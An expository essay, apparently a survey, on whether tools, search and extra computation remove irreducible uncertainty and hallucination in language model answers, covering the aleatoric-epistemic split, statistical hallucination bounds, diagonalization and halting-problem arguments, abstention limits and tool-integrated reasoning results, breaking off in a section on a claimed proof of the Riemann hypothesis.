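# Whether tools and additional compute remove irreducible uncertainty in language model answers to hard questions

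## What it means for an answer to stay uncertain

Large language models' answers to hard questions are often uncertain. A model may give different answers on different tries, or give one wrong answer with great confidence. It can remove some of this uncertainty by reasoning at length, drawing many answers, running code, searching the web, or asking the user what the question meant. Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that a stated set of resources cannot remove. The resources must be stated because a model that cannot answer a question alone may answer it easily with a calculator.

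### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads the question "What day of the week is 1 March 2150?" as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each run of the network over the sequence, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token that could come next. It might give 0.3 for "Sunday", 0.25 for "Monday", and most of the rest to the other five days. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, therefore write the model as a function from token sequences to probability distributions over the vocabulary. The function depends on the network's parameters, θ, which are numbers set by training. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete.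 Because the draw is random, two tries at the same question can give different days.

Before answering, the model can write out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, and each token of that text requires another forward pass. To find the weekday of 1 March 2150, for example, it might start from the fact that 1 March 2000 was a Wednesday. Each of the next 150 years moves the weekday forward by one day, and 36 leap days move it forward by 36 more (2100 is not a leap year). The total is 186 days, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7, and four days after Wednesday is Sunday. Test-time compute is the computation used on a single query like this, whether for longer reasoning, extra samples, search or checking.

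In a tool call, the model writes a request to an outside program, such as two lines of code for a date library. The program runs the code, and the output comes back as text for the model to read. A model that works through many such steps is an agent. If a user wants a calendar of public holidays for 2150, an agent might search for the rule that sets the date of Easter, write code, read an error message, fix the code and run it again. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a chain of actions and observations. An action can be a tool call, a question to the user or reasoning, and an observation is whatever comes back. The paper's example is a flight-booking agent that asks for the customer's ID and then queries a database. Each reply can narrow down what the customer wants.

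Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that noisy tools and changing environments also add uncertainty that nobody can estimate by inspecting the model alone. Because each step builds on the agent's earlier output, an early error can carry through to the final answer.

### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much anyone learns, because the outcome is random or the question has several right answers. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge or data would remove.

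*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) demonstrates the contrast with artificial questions, each a meaningless string of bits with a one-bit answer. Some questions kept a single randomly drawn answer, which a model could memorise. The others got a new random answer each time they came up, so there was nothing to memorise. A small language model, with about 100 million parameters, learned to copy an answer already in the prompt, right or wrong, if the question was of the first kind, but for the second kind an answer in the prompt did not change its prediction.

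The usual formula for the split comes from information theory:

H(y|x) = H(y|x,θ) + I(y;θ)

Here x is the question, y is the answer and θ is again the model's parameters. H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how widely probability spreads over the possible answers. It is zero when one answer is certain and one bit when two answers are equally likely. H(y|x) is the total uncertainty about the answer. H(y|x,θ), the aleatoric part, is the entropy that would remain for someone who knew the right parameters, averaged over all the parameter settings that the data leave plausible. I(y;θ), the epistemic part, is the mutual information between answer and parameters, which is how much learning the right parameters would reduce the entropy of the answer on average.

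Suppose the question is which side a coin will land on, and θ is the coin's chance of landing heads. If the coin is certainly fair, θ can only be 0.5. The total uncertainty is one bit and knowing θ removes none of it, so the formula gives 1 = 1 + 0. If the coin has either two heads or two tails, with even odds, the total is still one bit, but looking at the coin would remove all of it, so the formula gives 1 = 0 + 1. If the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and both are equally likely, the split is roughly 1 = 0.47 + 0.53. A forecaster would say "50%" in all three cases, so a user can't tell from the confidence figure alone whether it is worth finding out more.

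### Why the line between them moves

Researchers disagree about what the formula measures. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) show that rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict in a case equivalent to the coin with two heads or two tails. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the models that still fit the data, it is at its maximum, because the two remaining hypotheses predict opposite results. If it means the number of models that still fit, it is close to zero, because only two are left. They also report experiments by Mucsányi and co-authors in which estimates of the supposedly separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimators were measuring almost the same thing.

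The problem is worse for language models because, as Grünefeld and colleagues note, I(y;θ) has no tractable estimator for networks of that size. Even where one can compute the terms, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that they only estimate what people want to know, which is how far uncertainty would fall if the model could learn from unlimited data. These estimates can be very inaccurate.

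Whether uncertainty is "irreducible" depends on what one is allowed to do to reduce it, a more basic problem that a better estimator would not solve. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made this point about engineering risk analysis in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeler sees none. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* that even with a fair coin, someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance.

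Kirchhof and colleagues apply the argument to chatbots. Given only the conversation so far, the remaining uncertainty looks irreducible, but the model can reduce it by asking another question or looking something up. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this idea to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever uncertainty an available experiment would reduce, where an experiment may be a web search or a clarifying question. Their formula replaces θ with extra context C, so the reducible part is H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,C), with the second term averaged over the possible values of C. They add that Hou and co-authors had already computed this quantity for clarifying questions and labelled it aleatoric, while also recommending that the model ask the user and so remove it.

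Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the old terms remain useful in training, for instance in choosing which data to collect next. For a model with tools, though, the relative definition is more helpful, because a claim that uncertainty is irreducible is incomplete unless it specifies what cannot reduce it.

### Answers that are fixed but not yet worked out

The weekday question fits neither category well. Chance plays no part in it, and the model needs no further data, since the calendar rules and one known date determine the answer. Yet a model that must reply after a single forward pass might spread its probability evenly over the seven days, giving an entropy of about 2.8 bits. For one trained network, θ is fixed, so the formula would count all of that entropy as aleatoric. A few lines of arithmetic would then remove it without new data or any change to the parameters.

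Some measurements suggest that supposedly irreducible uncertainty can shrink as a model writes out its reasoning. Grünefeld and colleagues found that the average entropy of a small Qwen 2.5 model's predictions fell over the chain of thought as it worked through grade-school mathematics problems. They class this entropy as aleatoric, or irreducible, yet it fell while the model only wrote text. The evidence is only suggestive, because entropy at each step of the writing is not the same as uncertainty about the final answer. The entropy also fell in chains that ended in a wrong answer.

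Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about an answer that known facts determine but nobody has yet worked out. Numerical analysts have long dealt with it. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, give the example of the area under a certain curve. A computer can find the curve's height at any point in nanoseconds, but finding the exact area would in principle take infinitely many heights, so every real calculation leaves some uncertainty. They treat this uncertainty as missing information rather than chance.

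Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about statements that calculation alone can settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digit follows from the definition of π, so a reasoner whose probabilities respect logic must already be certain whether the claim is true. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses the term "logical uncertainty" for doubt about statements whose truth nobody has calculated. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements and refines them over time. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, which is a sensible estimate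 before the digit has been calculated.

More computation does not always produce the answer. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short secret seed into a long string, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce every bit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes that an observer without the seed, whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the seed's length, cannot distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses. (The existence of such generators is a conjecture, though modern cryptography relies on ideas of this kind.) Whether the string is random to an observer therefore depends on what information the observer has and how much they can compute.

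### Five sources of uncertainty

For a language model, asking where the uncertainty comes from is more useful than classifying it as reducible or irreducible.

Sometimes a model lacks a fact that is on record. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which team does Messi play for?" A model whose training ended before 2023 may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. More reasoning will not supply the missing fact, but a quick search will.

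Other facts are not recorded anywhere or concern events that have not happened yet. As far as anyone knows, nobody counted how many people crossed London Bridge on 3 May 1650. A model could look up London's population and estimate a plausible range, but it could not recover the exact number. The result of tomorrow's coin toss is also unknown today, but it can be checked after the toss.

An answer can also stay uncertain because the question has several readings. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. They cite a finding by Min and co-authors that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, are ambiguous in similar ways. Training on more data does not resolve this ambiguity, because even a complete list of release dates would not show which one the user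 wants, so the model has to ask.

A model may be unsure which weekday 1 March 2150 falls on only because it has not yet done the calculation. Code gives the answer immediately, and careful reasoning usually will too.

The last source of uncertainty is the model's own sampling. Suppose a model is asked whether 221 is prime (it is not, since 221 = 13 × 17) and answers correctly on 80% of independent tries. The majority among eleven answers is then right about 99% of the time. However, voting only amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. If the model is right on 30% of tries, the majority of eleven is right about 8% of the time, so the extra samples remove most of the randomness but make the answer worse.

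Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, draw the same distinction. More samples reduce random variation but can leave a shared mistake in place. In the weekday example, the shared mistake might be to count 2100 as a leap year. Every sample would then give Monday, and agreement among a hundred of them would not show that the answer is right. Some older results that they collect are consistent with this. With majority voting, Google's PaLM model went from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on common-sense questions. On problems with large numbers, OpenAI's Codex scored 23.1% when it reasoned in words and 61.2% when it wrote a program. Both models are long obsolete, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons do not isolate the cause. They offer their matching of failures to remedies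 as a hypothesis, and the table below is equally tentative.

| Source of uncertainty | Question | What removes it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is on record but the model lacks it | Which team does Messi play for? | Search | Longer reasoning, more samples |
| The fact is on no record, or lies in the future | How many people crossed London Bridge on 3 May 1650? | None (search and reasoning can narrow the range) | More samples, code, a question to the user |
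| The question has several readings | When did the first Harry Potter movie come out? | A question back to the user | Longer reasoning, more samples, code, search |
| Nobody has done the computation | What day of the week is 1 March 2150? | Code, often longer reasoning | More samples that share a mistake, a question to the user |
| The model's sampling is random | Is 221 a prime number? | More samples and a vote, if the model is usually right | A single fresh try |

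Most hard questions mix several of these sources of uncertainty. When a doctor asks which of two drugs will suit a patient better, the answer may be uncertain because of an unread trial, the ambiguity of "better", a calculation still to be done and chance, all at once. People disagree mainly about how large each share is in the questions users actually put to models.

Some argue that tools and compute will always leave some uncertainty, because errors are built into the way language models generate text and because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Others argue that most of the uncertainty in current answers comes from having the model work alone, and that tools and more compute can remove most of it. The two sides disagree about whether the limits of a single forward pass still apply to a model that can write out its reasoning and call programs, and about whether more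 compute helps when there is no way to check the answers. They also disagree about how to interpret results on hard benchmarks, whether models can tell which of their own answers are wrong, and whether better models are more reliable in use once people respond by giving them harder work.

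## The case that some uncertainty will always remain

In its post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI expects that accuracy "will never reach 100%", however large the model and however well it searches and reasons, because some real questions are "inherently unanswerable". Accuracy here is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so answering "I don't know" lowers it as much as a wrong answer does.

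OpenAI gives three reasons why a model may be unable to determine an answer: the information is unavailable, a small model has limited thinking ability, or the question is ambiguous. Only the first fully supports the claim that some uncertainty will always remain. A larger model may overcome limited thinking ability, and a user can often clarify an ambiguous question, but neither search nor reasoning can recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as the day a stray cat was born. One question about such a fact among a million others would keep accuracy below 100%, so the claim is hard to dispute. Accuracy can still be very high, and OpenAI acknowledges that some models come close to 100% on simple factual tests.

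There are two mathematical arguments for a stronger claim, one from statistics about how models learn and the other from the theory of computation about what any program can do.

### How training on true statements produces false ones

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the text of a huge corpus. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's post, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a good base model will hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if every statement in the corpus is true. (A version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.) In their opening example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday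 three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

The theory starts by comparing writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only valid statements has implicitly judged each candidate. So a model that cannot judge validity will also make mistakes when it writes.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues define a sorting test. Half of the statements in the test come from the training text, and are all valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from a set E of plausible errors. The base model sorts them by the probability it gives each one: a statement counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The paper then proves that

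err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Similarly, δ is small if the statements the model rates above the threshold make up about the same share of its output as of the training text.

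The factor of two comes from considering the two possible sorting mistakes separately. The first is that the model sorts a false statement as valid. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

Now suppose the model sorts some true statements as errors, and these statements make up 30% of the training text, so they make up 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, about 30% of its output also falls below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of that output, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so nearly all of it must be false. Again, the rate of false output is about twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

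The proof therefore depends on calibration, and Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce it. If δ were large, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions of the training text. Pretraining optimizes those predictions, so δ should be small in a well-trained model.

### The birthday bound

Some facts follow no pattern. In an example from OpenAI's post, an algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets as "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to label them with the pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture reveals it.

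The same is true of a person whose birthday never appears in the corpus. The model's behaviour cannot depend on a date it has never seen, so the date might as well be drawn at random after training. The model's error rate on this person in the sorting test is then one half, no better than a coin toss. Doubling that gives an error rate of about one when the model states such a birthday.

How often this happens depends on how many of the birthdays that come up are missing from the corpus. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but a method devised by Alan Turing and published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953 estimates how often they will come up. In a corpus of ten statements about birthdays, five might give Einstein's, three Marie Curie's, and the other two the birthdays of two obscure people, once each. Two of the ten statements concern a person who appears only once, so the method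 estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern somebody new. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the method becomes accurate with a large corpus.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. For patternless facts, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose that a corpus has a billion examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%. The second term is then about 0.55 percentage points and the third about 0.5. A perfectly calibrated base model must therefore give a wrong date at least 18.9% of the time, if people ask about each birthday as often as the corpus mentions it. With only a million examples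 the third term grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 7.7%.

The paper also describes a simple calibrated model that comes very close to the bound. It memorises every birthday in the corpus. For everyone else, it picks a random date in cases where the training text would have given an answer. With the same billion examples, its error rate is at most about 20%. All its errors concern people who are absent from the corpus. The singletons, people whom the corpus mentions once, matter only because their number gives a rough estimate of how many people are absent.

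The idea goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considered a model that writes text without a question to answer, such as a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why. If half of all such statements appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of those it writes. The 2025 paper extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

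Kalai and Vempala note that their bound does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or invented references to books and articles, since most publications appear many times on the web. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when they wrote, and a judge had fined lawyers $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. They suggest that limited model capacity may cause such errors, which a better model could avoid.

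More training data does not necessarily remove the problem. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of the Kalai–Vempala bound no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate above zero once the corpus is large enough. A second version, which also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest, rules out reaching zero hallucination through more data. The paper adds its own bound, under which a model hallucinates at a rate proportional to how often it goes beyond the statements in its training data.

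### What search and reasoning change

The birthday bound assumes that the model can use only its training examples. A model with a search engine can look up an obscure birthday missing from its training data if the date is online. As Kalai and colleagues point out, their general inequality also covers models with search, but search lowers the sorting error on the right-hand side, which lowers the guaranteed error rate. Kalai and Vempala had already recommended that models consult a database of facts when they answer, even one built entirely from the training data. When a search finds nothing, the model still lacks the answer, and most tests reward it for guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

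Reasoning helps with other errors, such as failing to do a computation when no fact is missing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably counted one D.

Some computations are too long for any realistic amount of reasoning. Kalai and colleagues give the example of being asked to decrypt a coded message. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program without the key can distinguish the real message from a random one better than chance, so a calibrated model that has learned to answer such questions will almost always be wrong. The coded message and the cipher determine the answer, but neither search nor feasible computation will find it unless the key leaks.

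Breaking a secure cipher is a better example of lasting uncertainty than the birthdays, because neither tool removes the uncertainty. The example is narrower, though, since few people ask a chatbot to do this.

### Diagonalization

The second argument leaves out training data and treats a language model as a program that takes a question and returns an answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes this argument using diagonalization, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

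1. List the models in order, and list all possible questions in order.
2. Write down every model's answer to every question in a table.
3. Define the truth so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on.

With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
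|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

The correct answers in the last row are the opposite of the answers on the diagonal, so each model gets at least one question wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program could generate the list. Xu and colleagues note that this covers every existing model, because their running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question.

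A small change to the argument makes the result look much worse. If questions can have many possible answers, one can define the correct answer to question 100 so that it differs from the answers of the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question. Model 7 is then wrong about question 7 and every question after it, and every model on the list fails on infinitely many questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

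Xu and colleagues reason that the limits of their formal world carry over to the real one because the formal world is part of it. This shows only that models would answer wrongly under some possible set of truths, and leaves open whether the questions people ask have answers of that kind. The construction defines the truth by contradicting the models, whereas facts such as the capital of France weren't chosen that way. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) offers a practical example, asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate, but few users need such a sentence.

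The diagonal truth is also computable. In the first construction, a program can answer question 7 correctly by running model 7 on it and returning something else. This program cannot be on the list, so if the list contains every model that runs in polynomial time, the program must take longer than polynomial time. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible for the models on the list, but a program with more computing time removes it.

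A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still fail rarely. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. If a model is wrong about every question after the twentieth, users will see an error only about once in a million queries. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They show that, with enough correct training data, a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even though the diagonal argument still holds.

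The method in Suzuki and colleagues' proof is impractical for building a reliable model, because it memorises the answers to all sufficiently short questions and the data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷¹ possible strings of 50 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge. They claim only that when a real model hallucinates, the cause is its data or its algorithm rather than diagonalization.

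They also assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects that assumption for general-purpose systems. Xu argues that the world is unbounded, so situations unlike those in training will always arise, and some errors are unavoidable. This argument is closer to the difficulty models face in practice, for example when a user asks about something that happened yesterday. It also makes the case depend on how fast the world changes and how quickly a model can look things up, which are empirical questions.

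### The halting problem

Diagonalization also establishes a limit that more computing power cannot remove. In 1936 Alan Turing used it to prove that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

The proof assumes that a perfect predictor exists, meaning a program that correctly predicts whether any given program will stop or run forever. One could then write a second program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "it stops" and stopping if the prediction is "it runs forever". The predictor is wrong either way, so no perfect predictor exists.

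A language model that answers such questions is a program, with or without a code interpreter. In either case, there is a contrary program that it gets wrong or never answers. Xu and colleagues concede that their theorem about individual models does not apply to a model with external knowledge or tools, because that model learns about the truth from more than training examples. Turing's result still applies to such a model, at least if its tools are computers.

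Turing ruled out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. His result does not show that the question is unanswerable for any particular program. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem by checking larger and larger numbers will never stop. Running it for any length of time would not have shown this, but mathematicians established it in the 1990s by proving the theorem, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it.

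Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, try to draw a much broader conclusion from the halting problem. They divide producing an answer into stages: gathering the training data, retrieving facts, interpreting the user's intent, generating text and checking it. They argue that every stage has a non-zero probability of hallucination that no improvement can remove. Their claim about training data is sound, since no finite dataset contains every true fact.

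The other steps are weaker. Banerjee and colleagues assume that the collection of documents grows towards infinity when they argue that a model cannot reliably retrieve a fact, but a real collection is finite and a program can search all of it. They also argue that a model cannot determine in advance when its own output will end. In practice developers cap the length of the output, so one can find out by running the model until it stops or reaches the cap. A proof that no method handles every case does not show that a method has some chance of failing in each case. For example, a pocket calculator adds correctly even though the halting problem applies to it in the same sense as to any other computer.

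Banerjee and colleagues illustrate their argument with a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence, preceded by a note that five words are left, preceded by a note that ten words are left, and so on without end. The correct output would have no beginning. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all produced something else, which Banerjee and colleagues count as hallucination. A better reply would have been that the task has no finite answer.

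### What a model that abstains still cannot do

Kalai and colleagues, who proved the statistical bounds, also give the strongest reply to all these arguments. They write that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" whenever it can't answer from these. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. The theorem does not apply to it because it is not calibrated, meaning that its output no longer matches the statistics of ordinary text. Post-training can move a model in this direction. Xu and colleagues likewise accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

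OpenAI holds both that accuracy will never reach 100% and that hallucination is avoidable. These claims are compatible because a model that replies "I don't know" whenever it would otherwise be wrong makes no errors but still leaves some questions unanswered.

A model that always abstained would never be wrong, but it would be useless. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, uses classical results in logic to derive a limit on how much a model can answer without ever being wrong. Some statements of ordinary arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, have a proof from the standard axioms, some have a disproof, and some have neither. Imamura shows that no program that always replies "yes", "no" or "abstain" can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one, even if it is free to abstain on the rest. If such a program is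 never wrong, it must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof.

A program could try to settle a mathematical statement by checking all possible proofs in order. It will eventually find a proof or disproof if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever. To guarantee a reply, the program needs a time limit, and any computable rule for setting that limit will end the search too early for some statements that can be proved or disproved from the axioms.

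Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real systems err or abstain. It also applies only to sufficiently rich subjects. For example, one method can settle every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, although Xu and colleagues note that the time it needs can grow doubly exponentially with the statement's length. A question that the axioms leave open may still have a good answer. If asked whether the continuum hypothesis (a claim about the sizes of infinite sets) is true, a model can correctly reply, as Suzuki and colleagues suggest, that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

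The pessimistic case is therefore right that no system can answer every question correctly, whatever its tools and computing power. Abstention protects users from false answers if the model can identify when to abstain, but it does not provide the correct ones. A model that replies "I don't know" when asked for the stray cat's birthday avoids an error, but the owner still does not know the date.

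## The case that tools and computing power remove most of it

On the optimistic view, most uncertainty in practice comes from a missing calculation or look-up, which tools and additional compute can supply. People ask which of two mortgages costs less over 25 years, whether a new medicine interacts with an old one, or why a program crashes on startup. A model's answer from memory may be uncertain because the model has not done the sums, read the leaflet or run the program. One unanswerable question in a million would keep a model's accuracy below 100%, but it would not affect people who ask other questions.

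Whether tools and computing power remove most irreducible uncertainty depends on which questions people ask, so no theorem could establish that they do. But a theorem can show that tools let a model produce answers it would otherwise almost never reach. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove two such results about models that write code, read its output and continue reasoning.

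### Reading an answer instead of guessing it

Developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Wu and co-authors argued that, without tools, this only shifts probability among texts that the original model could already write, a limit they called an "invisible leash". Lin and Xu start from this supposed limit. Since a model may give almost any text some tiny probability, they count only texts that the model writes with a probability of at least a threshold, ε.

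The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string if that input is repeated. The problem is to state the box's output for an input x.

1. A model with access to the box sends it x and reads the output.
2. A model without access must guess all m bits, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ.
3. If the two models are otherwise identical, then q = p × 2⁻ᵐ, where p is the probability that the model with the tool writes a particular correct solution and q is the probability that the text-only model writes it.
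4. If m is large enough, q is below the threshold and p is above it.

If p is one half, the text-only model writes the solution about once in two million tries with 20 bits, and less than once in 10⁷⁷ tries with 256 bits.

The proof works because the box's output is random and reasoning can't produce it, which also makes the box a good model of a look-up. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to web search, where a model without the tool would have to guess the missing facts token by token. For example, if the last seven digits of a phone number follow no pattern, a guess has a one in ten million chance of being right.

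The box is a worse model of a calculation. Lin and Xu describe it as an idealization of real hash functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. But SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle work through in writing. The amount of writing this takes is what matters for calculations.

### The cost of writing out a loop

A chain of thought lets a model carry out calculations too long for one forward pass, but every step uses tokens. Suppose a problem requires checking each whole number up to ten million. A Python loop can do this in a few dozen tokens, and hardly more if the limit is ten billion. In prose, the model has to write out each check, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens per number. Lin and Xu capped answers in their experiments at 16,384 tokens, enough to check about 1,600 numbers.

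The second theorem generalizes the example. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out within B tokens, including whatever it sends to the tool and reads back. For any budget, some loop is too long to fit when written out in prose but fits when written as code. Anything feasible without the tool stays feasible with it, because the model does not have to use the tool. The tool therefore strictly enlarges the set of feasible strategies.

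The theorem concerns the number of tokens, but a program also takes time to run. A short loop can be written to try every key to a secure cipher, but no computer could finish running it, so the coded message in Kalai and colleagues' example stays secret. A model writing in prose also doesn't always need to imitate a loop step by step. For example, it can add up the numbers from one to ten million with the formula n(n+1)/2.

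### Results on competition problems

Lin and Xu tested their theory with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. They trained one version to run Python while reasoning and compared it with a text-only version on competition problems, drawing up to 256 answers per problem. The table shows coverage (pass@k), the share of problems on which at least one of k answers is right. AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and Omni-MATH-512 is a selection of 512 very difficult olympiad-level problems.

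| Answers drawn | AIME 2025, text only | AIME 2025, with Python | Omni-MATH-512, text only | Omni-MATH-512, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 87.9% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

On both sets, eight answers with Python covered more problems than 256 answers without it. On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 1.8% that the text-only model did solve. (These are shares of all 512 problems. On AIME, the gap at 256 answers amounts to three problems.)

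Lin and Xu trained the Python version with reinforcement learning and compared it with plain Qwen3-8B, so the training may account for some of the gap, particularly when each model gives only one answer. The gap at 256 answers is better evidence for the tool, because Yue and co-authors had found that reinforcement learning without tools often raises the success rate of a single answer but reduces the number of problems the model can solve in many tries.

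Python helped even on problems with no obvious calculation. Lin and Xu used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate how easily each problem could be solved with a standard algorithm. On the least suitable problems, the Python version still led by about 9% at 256 answers. One of their transcripts suggests how code can help with a problem that also needs insight. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with neither number above 100, for which a polygon with m sides of one length and n sides of another fits inside a certain circle. The model derived an equation from the geometry and, because the equation might have no exact solution, wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs.

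After 256 answers with Python, 18% of the Omni-MATH-512 problems remained unsolved. Coverage also overstates the model's usefulness, because one right answer among 256 helps a user only if something can identify it. Still, this was a small model in 2025. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use Python, and it reached 99.2% on the same AIME problems.

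### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence for the optimistic view comes from mathematics, where a program can check an answer that people find very hard to judge. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. Writing proofs this way used to require special expertise. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can check their own papers.

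On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. The proof also covered the generalized hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions.

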